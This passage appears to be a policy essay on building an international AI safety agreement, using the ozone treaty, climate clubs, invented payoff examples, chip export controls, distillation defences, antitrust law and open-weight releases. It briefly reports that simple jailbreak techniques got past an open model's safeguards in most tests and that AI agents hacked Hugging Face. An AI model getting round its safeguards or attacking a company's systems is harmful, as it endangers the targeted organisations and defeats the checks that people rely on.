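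Under the amended version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, even if it joined the original treaty. A state therefore cannot sign the mild first version, refuse all the later ones and keep its full trading rights. Company pledges usually leave this loophole open. Closing it mattered because the first version was too weak. In one projection cited by OECD, skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no treaty and double under the 1987 limits. Under the Copenhagen limits, they would peak at about 10 percent above normal around 2060.

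### Ten more years and a fund

The 1987 text also gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. But very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the members met in London in 1990, and India and China made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

After hard negotiations, the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Rich countries promised $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. They agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Rich and developing countries each hold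 seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that approves projects. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of each group, so neither group can control the money alone.

Besides costing money, these inducements let developing countries increase their use of the controlled chemicals. Between 1986 and 1994, China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, as the rules allowed. World production and consumption had still fallen by about 60 percent by 1993, because cuts by rich countries, which had used much more to begin with, outweighed these increases. Many developing countries also moved faster than they had to. Of the 60 with approved plans in 1995, 46 had committed to finish before their 2010 deadline.

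### From eleven members to 198

By September 1997 the treaty had 163 members, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen amendment. Many members therefore fell under the rule that treated them as outsiders for the newer chemicals. UNEP counted 198 members in November 2024.

In October 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as well. HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and are harmless to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment has two participation thresholds, set out in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). The limits needed 20 ratifications and could start on 1 January 2019 at the earliest. The trade measures needed 70 and cannot start before 1 January 2033.

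Members reached the first threshold in November 2017, more than a year early. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) records 169 ratifications by 7 November 2025, well above the second threshold of seventy, so the trade measures will take effect on the date already set. The second threshold was probably set higher because a ban by only twenty countries would have cut them off from most of the market while barely hurting anyone outside. A ban by seventy or more would put more pressure on outsiders, and the remaining 29 countries know when it will begin. The threshold is still a crude test, since seventy small importers could have met it as easily as seventy large ones.

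### The tipping point among ten developers

The example of the ten invented developers shows why the size of the group matters so much. As before, each signatory lowers everyone's risk by an amount worth 1, gives up 3.5 and loses 0.5 to each outsider. Suppose each signatory also imposes a loss of 0.6 on each outsider. With six signatories, an outsider's payoff then falls from 6 to 6 − 3.6 = 2.4.

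| Others already in (invented example) | Joining pays | Staying out paid before | Staying out pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 3.6 |

A developer still does slightly better outside the agreement when six others have signed, but it does better by joining once seven have. Its signature then makes joining more attractive for the next developer. The tipping point, the number of signatories beyond which each remaining outsider gains by joining, therefore lies between six and seven here.

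A threshold of eight is therefore self-sustaining. A developer that left the eight would drop from 3.5 to 2.8, even if the other seven carried on without it. In the earlier version, refusing was attractive because the rest were willing to carry on anyway. Now refusing while the rest carry on leaves a developer worse off, so the signatories no longer need to threaten to abandon the practice. The ninth developer gains 1.8 by joining and the tenth gains 2.9.

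Signing early is also safe, because once the eight-member threshold is met, every signatory is better off inside. With a threshold of six, the agreement could stop growing at six members. The six would get 0.5 each, the four outsiders would get 2.4 each, and none of the four would want to be the seventh member.

If *t* is the loss that each signatory imposes on each outsider, an outsider gains by joining once the number of signatories exceeds (*c* + *d*(*n* − 1) − *b*)/(*d* + *t*). In the invented example, this is 7/1.1, or about 6.4. If *t* were below about 0.28, even the tenth developer would stay out. If *t* were 1, five signatories would be enough for outsiders to start joining.

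The measure also reduces the damage from developers that refuse to join for unrelated reasons. In the earlier calculation, with a 10 percent chance of each developer refusing, a threshold of eight gave an average total gain of 41, because willing developers stayed out once they were no longer needed. With the measure, every willing developer joins, and the average rises to about 48, even after subtracting the remaining outsiders' losses.

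The calculation omits what signatories lose by imposing the measure, including customers, suppliers and the cost of checking goods. If each signatory lost 0.4 for each outsider, the eighth developer would get only 2.7 by joining, and the threshold would have to rise to nine. A trade ban can also help signatories. If it stopped outsiders from taking any of their business, *d* would fall to 0 and the tipping point would drop to between four and five. Which effect is larger depends on the industry.

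The example also treats all markets alike. A real outsider that sells mainly to two countries will care whether those two have joined, but hardly at all whether the agreement has seven members or eight.

### Why countries joined

South Korea is the clearest case of a country joining because of trade. By 1990 it was making 52 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used, up from 36 percent a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of adapting well above what the Fund was likely to pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty put at risk its access to its main markets, the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992. Many of those exports would have come under the fourth step, because electronics factories used CFCs mostly as solvents. The members gave up that step as impractical in 1993, but by then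 the threat seems to have already worked.

Barrett argues that the threat was credible because members stood to gain from carrying it out. Without a ban, they would have lost production to outsiders with no benefit to the ozone layer. Barrett also writes that the restrictions "have not been imposed", because the threat was enough. This fits the bans on products better, but is hard to reconcile with the import ban on the chemicals, which took effect in 1990, when most developing countries had not yet joined.

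Trade measures can't be the whole explanation, because they were in the text from 1987 and few developing countries responded to them in the first three years. The OECD thinks that the Fund brought in India and China, and that the trade measures then made joining the best choice for practically everyone else. This pattern fits a tipping point, but we would expect the same pattern if most countries had been waiting for the money, and the OECD admits that it can't separate the causes.

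Substitutes deserve some of the credit because they turned out to be much cheaper than industry had predicted. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. If *c* falls far enough, countries need neither a penalty nor a fund. But the treaty partly caused the fall. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer of CFCs, announced that it could have alternatives on the market within five years, given appropriate incentives, and a treaty that closed the old market was a strong incentive. Hardly anyone expected such low costs in 1987, so they explain the quick later cuts better than they explain that year's signatures.

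The concentration of production also helped. As Barrett points out, the companies that made the old chemicals were also the best placed to make the replacements, so they stood to gain from the change. Concentration also strengthened the trade measures. Most countries had to import CFCs, and once the main producers had joined, an outsider risked losing its supply immediately, while members could phase theirs out over years.

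The most serious challenge to the trade explanation is that some countries had no dilemma, because *b* was greater than *c* for them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2019) notes that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States, among others, even if nobody else did. The United States had already banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps.

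This explains who made up the first two thirds, but not why South Korea or India joined. The most plausible explanation is that self-interest got the treaty started, money brought in the largest developing countries, and the trade measures discouraged countries from being among the last to stay out. If so, a trade measure would probably be much less effective in a field where no large party is willing to go first.

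### Climate clubs

Economists have tried to turn this approach into a general design, and the best-known version is the climate club proposed by Nordhaus (2015) in *Climate Clubs*. Members agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus chose a flat tariff because a tariff based on the carbon used to make each product would be complicated and would persuade few countries to join. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. The Montreal members had much the same difficulty with goods made with CFCs.

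In one worked example, the United States decides whether to join the other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. With no tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Almost all of the $35.5 billion comes from its own tariffs on countries still outside, so that gain would disappear if everyone joined. But the United States would then face tariffs from every other country if it left.

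Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brought in nearly every region, and at $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff, the highest in the study, did not bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from the tariff stays the same.

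In the invented example, too, a trade measure of a given size can support only a practice of moderate cost. If the practice cost each developer 7 instead of 3.5, full participation would still be worth 3 to each of them. But the last developer would get 3.6 by staying out once the other nine had signed, so it would not join despite the trade measure.

Later studies disagree about how large the tariff has to be. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would charge $110 a ton and put a 50 percent tariff on goods from outside, and would still not include Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. A tariff that high has a significant cost for members. Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* warns of collateral damage to their economies, whereas Nordhaus's model assumes that a country gains by imposing a small tariff.

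The most common objection to tariffs on outsiders is that the outsiders would retaliate. Nordhaus assumes that a change in trade law would prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, drop that assumption and find that tariffs then help in fewer circumstances. Depending on the numbers, countries either remain in a prisoner's dilemma or face a tipping point, where everyone does well if enough countries join and badly if too few do.

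If each outsider in the invented example retaliates by imposing a loss of 0.6 on each signatory, the members of an agreement with six signatories get −1.9 each instead of 0.5. The eighth developer gets 2.3 by joining and 2.8 by staying out, so the self-sustaining threshold rises from eight to nine. Hagen and Schneider (2021) reach the same conclusion with a model of climate treaties. When outsiders retaliate, sanctions make membership less attractive in a small group and more attractive in a large one, so they are useful only after a large group has formed. Even then, the damage to trade can outweigh the benefit to the climate. Given these results, the Kigali Amendment's higher threshold for its trade measures looks sensible.

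Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in the laboratory. Players did not always choose to link trade to the common good, and when they did, they sometimes failed to coordinate and ended up in a trade war. The safest rule applied the link only if a majority, or in some cases a larger share, voted for it, and committed everyone who voted yes to contribute, which made a trade war very unlikely. This rule resembles a participation threshold that covers both the trade measure and the costly duty, so that no signatory can punish outsiders for refusing a duty it does not carry out itself.

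Barrett warns that strong penalties can also weaken an agreement, because negotiators who expect to face them may water down its duties. The penalties would also have to cover members that break their promises, because otherwise a country could escape them by joining and then doing nothing.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) describes how a small group could get around some of this. Countries outside the core avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the core's carbon price, which the core sets low enough that they would rather comply than retaliate. If the United States and the European Union formed an ordinary club on their own, the world would achieve 9 percent of the emissions cut that full cooperation would bring, only slightly more than the 7 percent it would achieve without any cooperation. If the same two willing members started a tiered club, with everyone else charging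 43 percent of the core's price, the world would achieve 32 percent.

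## Putting pressure on developers that stay outside

Members of the ozone treaty controlled the chemicals that outsiders needed and the largest markets for products containing them. A frontier developer needs customers and chips, whether it owns the chips or rents them from a data center, and it may want access to better models than its own. Possible members of an AI agreement control all of these, so in principle they could cut off a developer that refuses to sign.

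Governments and companies already withhold several of these benefits, mostly from Chinese developers, so we can see how much pressure this creates. But the United States adopted its restrictions for national advantage, not to reward joining an agreement, and no developer can escape them by adopting a safety practice.

| What signatories could use | Who controls it | Whom it hurts most | Main way round it | Main cost to the user |
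|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allies | Developers without a domestic supply | Foreign subsidiaries, smuggling, homemade chips | Lost sales |
| Cloud computing | Data center owners and the governments that license their chips | Developers that rent | Separate smaller contracts | Idle data centers |
| Markets and public contracts | Governments of large economies | Developers that sell abroad | Free downloads | Less choice for domestic buyers |
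| Access to leading models | Their developers | Developers that train on other models' answers | Covert accounts | Trouble for honest customers |
| Sanctions | Mainly the United States | Companies that need American technology or finance | Suppliers elsewhere | Disruption and retaliation |

### Chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the whole supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024). A few governments could therefore cut off a developer outside the agreement from these chips without anyone else's help.

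In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, Uren (2026) cites two journalists who toured Chinese AI labs in May and heard almost every researcher they met complain that their company had too little advanced compute. But pressure from a chip shortage builds slowly, because a developer that can't buy new chips can keep training on its old ones for years, whereas a factory that runs out of CFCs has to stop.

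Chinese companies can get round the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme introduced under Biden. According to Quartz (2026), that may have let Chinese companies acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued guidance saying that a licence had been required all along if the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese. China can also make its own chips, though this is slower, and each tightening of the controls gives it more reason to do so.

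Export controls also burden the country that imposes them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control would shut American technology companies out of major foreign markets and could even endanger the American lead. The US government loosened its rules somewhat in January 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews sales of certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

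### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026 a developer that couldn't buy American chips could legally rent them abroad. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing sold over a network, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that closes much of this gap. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Their subsidiaries count too. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed.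 An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of Huawei's site at Horinger. Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Early reports suggest that losing access to overseas compute would slow a developer down. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With yearly releases, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. This would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before.

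A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting from several operators. The rule adds up the chips in data centers that share a network, so the customer would have to use data centers that don't share one. This setup might work for answering users' questions, but it is poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly.

Much of the cost falls on data center owners in other countries. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The rule may have caused the drop, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

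Rented compute is useful for an agreement because signatories can provide it on the day a developer joins and cut it off on the day the developer leaves. O'Keefe worries that a state could join an agreement, collect chips and model weights as its reward, and then leave with them, which it couldn't do with rented compute.

### Markets and public contracts

A government can refuse to buy from non-signatories or bar their products from its market. Public procurement is the easier place to start, because public buyers already set conditions for suppliers and could add another. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists procurement bans among the steps Washington has preferred to a general ban. However, a developer that never expected to win a government contract loses nothing from such a ban.

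A general ban would reach more developers and do more damage at home. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face responded when OpenAI's agents hacked it. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Under a ban, it would have needed another tool. A ban on a model that anyone can download is also hard to enforce.

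Banning products made with an outsider's AI would be harder still. The ozone treaty's members gave up on a similar ban as impractical, and computer code written with a non-signatory's model looks much like any other code.

### Access to the signatories' own models

Developers can train a model on the answers of a more capable one, a method called distillation. A developer outside the agreement that does this depends on the companies it competes with, so those companies have some power over it.

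The practice caused a public dispute in July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which showed Chinese organisations finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

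American developers have responded with technical defences. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Such restrictions also affect customers who had good reasons to edit their conversations.

The defences seem to have had some effect. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The new chip rule could delay it until 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and by Zhipu's account performs like models about three or four times its size. So Zhipu may have partly made up for the loss with better engineering.

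Some experts doubt that distillation matters much. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think it could explain Kimi K3's performance, and Uren reports that Lambert thinks it is becoming less important as training methods change. Ball's opinion deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the Chinese labs are accused of copying. If Ball and Lambert are right, cutting off access would delay an outsider but not stop it.

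### The threat of sanctions

In the same dispute, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Anyone supplying American goods or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any company to the list over distillation.

Unlike the ozone treaty's members, the United States might hurt itself by carrying out its threat. After Bessent's statement, 76 companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Uren concludes that punishing the Chinese labs could help the leading American developers but would probably harm the wider economy. Chinese developers can see this too, so signatories that want their threats to work should prefer measures they could live with for years.

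### Why these measures have no tipping point

BIS (2026) says that the new rule should prevent uses of American technology that threaten national security. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The official reasons do not include getting anyone to adopt a safety practice. The restrictions depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so they would still apply to Moonshot if it followed the whole specimen clause, and would not limit how many chips an American developer could buy if it rejected the clause.

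In the example of ten invented developers, if seven sign and each imposes a loss of 0.6 on an outsider, the outsider loses 4.2 in total. This gives the outsider a reason to join only if joining ends the loss.

| Seven others already in (invented example) | Joining pays | Staying out pays |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Penalty that ends on joining | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Penalty that continues regardless | −0.7 | 2.8 |

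With no penalty, the developer does better by 3.5 if it stays out. With a penalty that continues whether or not the developer joins, it still does better by 3.5 outside, because it loses 4.2 either way. Such a penalty does not change the gap between staying out and joining, whatever the size of the penalty or the number of signatories, so it cannot produce a tipping point.

The outsider also has to believe that the signatories will lift the penalty once it joins. In the invented example, with seven others in the agreement, joining is worthwhile only if the outsider puts the chance of this above 83 percent. With nine others in, 46 percent is enough. A government that loosened its chip rules in January and tightened them in November, both times for its own reasons, would find it hard to assure an outsider that the penalty will be lifted.

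Evasion also weakens the pressure. If outsiders in the invented example could avoid half of the penalty, each signatory would impose a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.6. The tipping point would then rise from between six and seven signatories to between eight and nine, and only an agreement with all ten members would hold together without further threats.

Controls that a developer cannot escape by joining can still help an agreement start, because they may make outsiders less able to take business from signatories. In the invented example, if signatories lost no business to outsiders, four developers would be enough to start the agreement instead of six. But a developer would still lose 2.5 by joining, so the group would not grow.

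BIS could give developers a way out of chip restrictions without creating a new kind of rule. The January policy already attaches conditions to chip sales, including third-party testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely. BIS could add the condition that the developer has adopted a particular safety practice and admits inspectors.

Access to chips is a difficult reward to offer a developer for joining. Countries that joined the ozone treaty regained access to chemicals they had promised to phase out, whereas a developer that regained access to chips could build more capable models. The American controls are meant to prevent that, and it might add to the danger. Supervised access to rented compute is a smaller concession and probably an easier one to offer.

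### Three designs with a way in

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. An uncertified state could end both bans by regulating its developers to the common standard.

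Each state would normally rather leave the expense of punishing outsiders to others. To counter this, the proposal would eventually let a state keep its own certificate only if it had written the trade bans into its own law. Punishing outsiders would then be the default, and states would need to act together to avoid it.

Trager and colleagues admit that this could work in reverse, since one important market's departure might set off a series of others. The same can happen in the invented example. Eight members are stable, but if one leaves for an unrelated reason, each of the other seven would get 2.0 inside and 2.4 outside, and so would have a reason to leave too. A ninth member would protect the agreement against one such departure.

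Certifying states also means that a careful company in a lax country cannot qualify on its own. But each company's own government inspects it, which makes trade secrets less likely to leak to rival states.

The Financial Action Task Force is a partial precedent. It sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They also note that it is hard to tell whether this has reduced money laundering.

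Trade law probably does not rule out restrictions on developers that stay outside an agreement. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life or essential security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Under the exception for protecting life, a ban based on how a country regulates AI should be easier to defend than one based on where a company has its headquarters.

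O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" relies more on restricting access to chips and adds a reward for members. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with poorer members, and jointly deny chips and cloud computing to states that might undercut the agreement. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of those supplies. The benefits could include cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models, much as the ozone treaty's fund paid developing countries' extra costs.

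O'Keefe acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether states can check compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may go easy on their own leading companies. O'Keefe would admit most states that accept the terms but does not settle whether to limit membership to democracies. That choice matters a great deal because a club of democracies would impose another penalty on China that it could not escape by accepting the terms.

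The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, proposes the most forceful design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start with a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries also restrained everyone else.

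MIRI's draft treaty would deny advanced chips to states outside it and bar them from selling AI services to members. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Citizens of member states could not fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, even in non-member states. A state that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters.

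One objection to an agreement that some countries don't join is that careful countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that outsiders are expensive to monitor, that they can host secret projects for members, and that their companies can undercut those that pay for safety. Even a few leading researchers moving abroad could greatly help an outside project.

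Its main reply is that outsiders would not have the chips, since hardly anyone else could make up-to-date AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. This is persuasive for third countries. Chip controls would be very strong once both the United States and China had joined, but they are a much less certain way of making either of them join, which is the design's weakest point. Outsiders could also find ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips, although the MIRI team expects this to take a state with little compute many years.

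As a last resort, the draft treaty allows members to go beyond sanctions and use cyberattacks or seize or destroy hardware. A state that agrees with MIRI that superintelligence could kill everyone may find these measures reasonable. But they would be far out of proportion as a way to stop a company from rewarding its models' reasoning notes, and states that suspected a treaty might lead to such measures could refuse to sign even a mild one.

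### Laws that make a signature less important

In the European Union, developers have legal duties whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act sets obligations for developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they are based, and adds safety duties for the most capable models. The code, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

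A company that does not sign must show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Signing can also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

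A law that binds every developer in a market removes much of the free-rider problem. Suppose a law made all ten invented developers pay the 3.5 for the safety practice, whether or not they signed a code. Signing would then cost nothing extra and would save some paperwork, so each developer would have a reason to sign even if no other did. The code would need no threshold or tipping point. A developer could still avoid the law by keeping its models out of the market, so such a law works better for the EU than it would for a small country.

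American state laws also bind developers regardless of what they have agreed to, although the states have no code to sign. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois starts at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

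None of these laws requires a developer to leave its models' reasoning notes alone. But California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a drafter could require signatories to include the practice in theirs. Their promise to competitors would then also be a legal duty, though a company could still change its framework if it published its reasons.

The laws have gaps. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Because coverage depends on revenue, the law may also miss a developer that gives away a very capable model and earns little from it.

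### What companies may do together

Without government help, signatories might want to apply the pressure themselves. Suppose the six companies in the White House accord agreed not to sell chips, computing power or model access to any developer that refused to sign. Under American law, this could be an illegal group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone.

A joint boycott may break antitrust law even if it serves a good cause. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said the boycott would not have been justified even if the copying was itself illegal. A joint boycott of companies that distil other developers' models would closely resemble that case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers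 defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court rejected the argument. Courts now judge some boycotts more leniently, but they are strictest when the group controls something its rivals need to compete. Nvidia and the leading developers might well be such a group.

A company acting alone has much more freedom to choose its customers than companies acting together, so Anthropic can tighten its own defences against distillation without anyone else's agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law. The safest arrangement is therefore for companies to agree on the safety practice and governments to decide what happens to companies that refuse it.

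Even talking about a slowdown carries some legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are fairly weak evidence of a conspiracy, but a signed pledge with a clause against outsiders would give any future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

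Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would help companies that mainly fear the government, because they would know what regulators are unlikely to challenge. Only a law could stop private lawsuits like the one in September, since regulators' guidance does not bind private plaintiffs. One bill before Congress, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect AI companies that share information about security risks, including distillation. Similar protection for talks about safety practices and participation thresholds would remove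 an obstacle to an agreement, and it need not allow companies to punish developers that stay out.

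## Handling open-weight releases by non-signatories

Signatories can put pressure on a developer that sells access to its models by targeting its customers, accounts and servers. Once a developer publishes its weights, penalties can still hurt the company, but they don't affect the copies other people have downloaded. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies outside the White House accord, so an agreement that starts with American developers would face this problem immediately.

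### What changes once the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair broken safeguards, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Before release, a developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

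Researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese open models.

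Open models are also cheap to run. AISI ran simulated attacks in which a model could read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The discount is smaller for the best open model. Willison (2026) found in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

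Any company with enough chips can run an open model and sell access to it, including in countries where the developer doesn't operate. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of compute, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A closed developer would have had to turn those customers away, but other companies could serve them once Moonshot published the weights. A chip shortage therefore does less to keep a non-signatory from taking signatories' business if its models are open-weight.

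A single open-weight release by a non-signatory can be enough to break an agreement. In the invented example, each of the four outsiders lowers each signatory's payoff by 0.5, and the six signatories end up with 0.5 each. If one outsider publishes its weights and lowers each signatory's payoff by 1.5 instead, they end up with −0.5 each. The smallest worthwhile coalition then rises to seven, assuming the open developer stays out.

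Any threat against an open-weight developer has to work before it releases the weights. A ban on trading with Moonshot might delay its next model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on every computer that already holds it. American law offers little help, since even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the weights of some advanced closed models, exempted published weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes this gap.

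### How far behind the open models are

The 93-day lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a general index designed to compare models over time. Kimi scored 337 on it, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. An agreement that refers to a lag should therefore specify either the lag at release or the current lag. The lag at release also varies between models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

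Open models seem to be further behind closed ones in hacking than in general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October, Barry compares models on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's capability index. GLM-5.3, the top open model on that index, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open models since January trailed by four months on average on the general version of the index.

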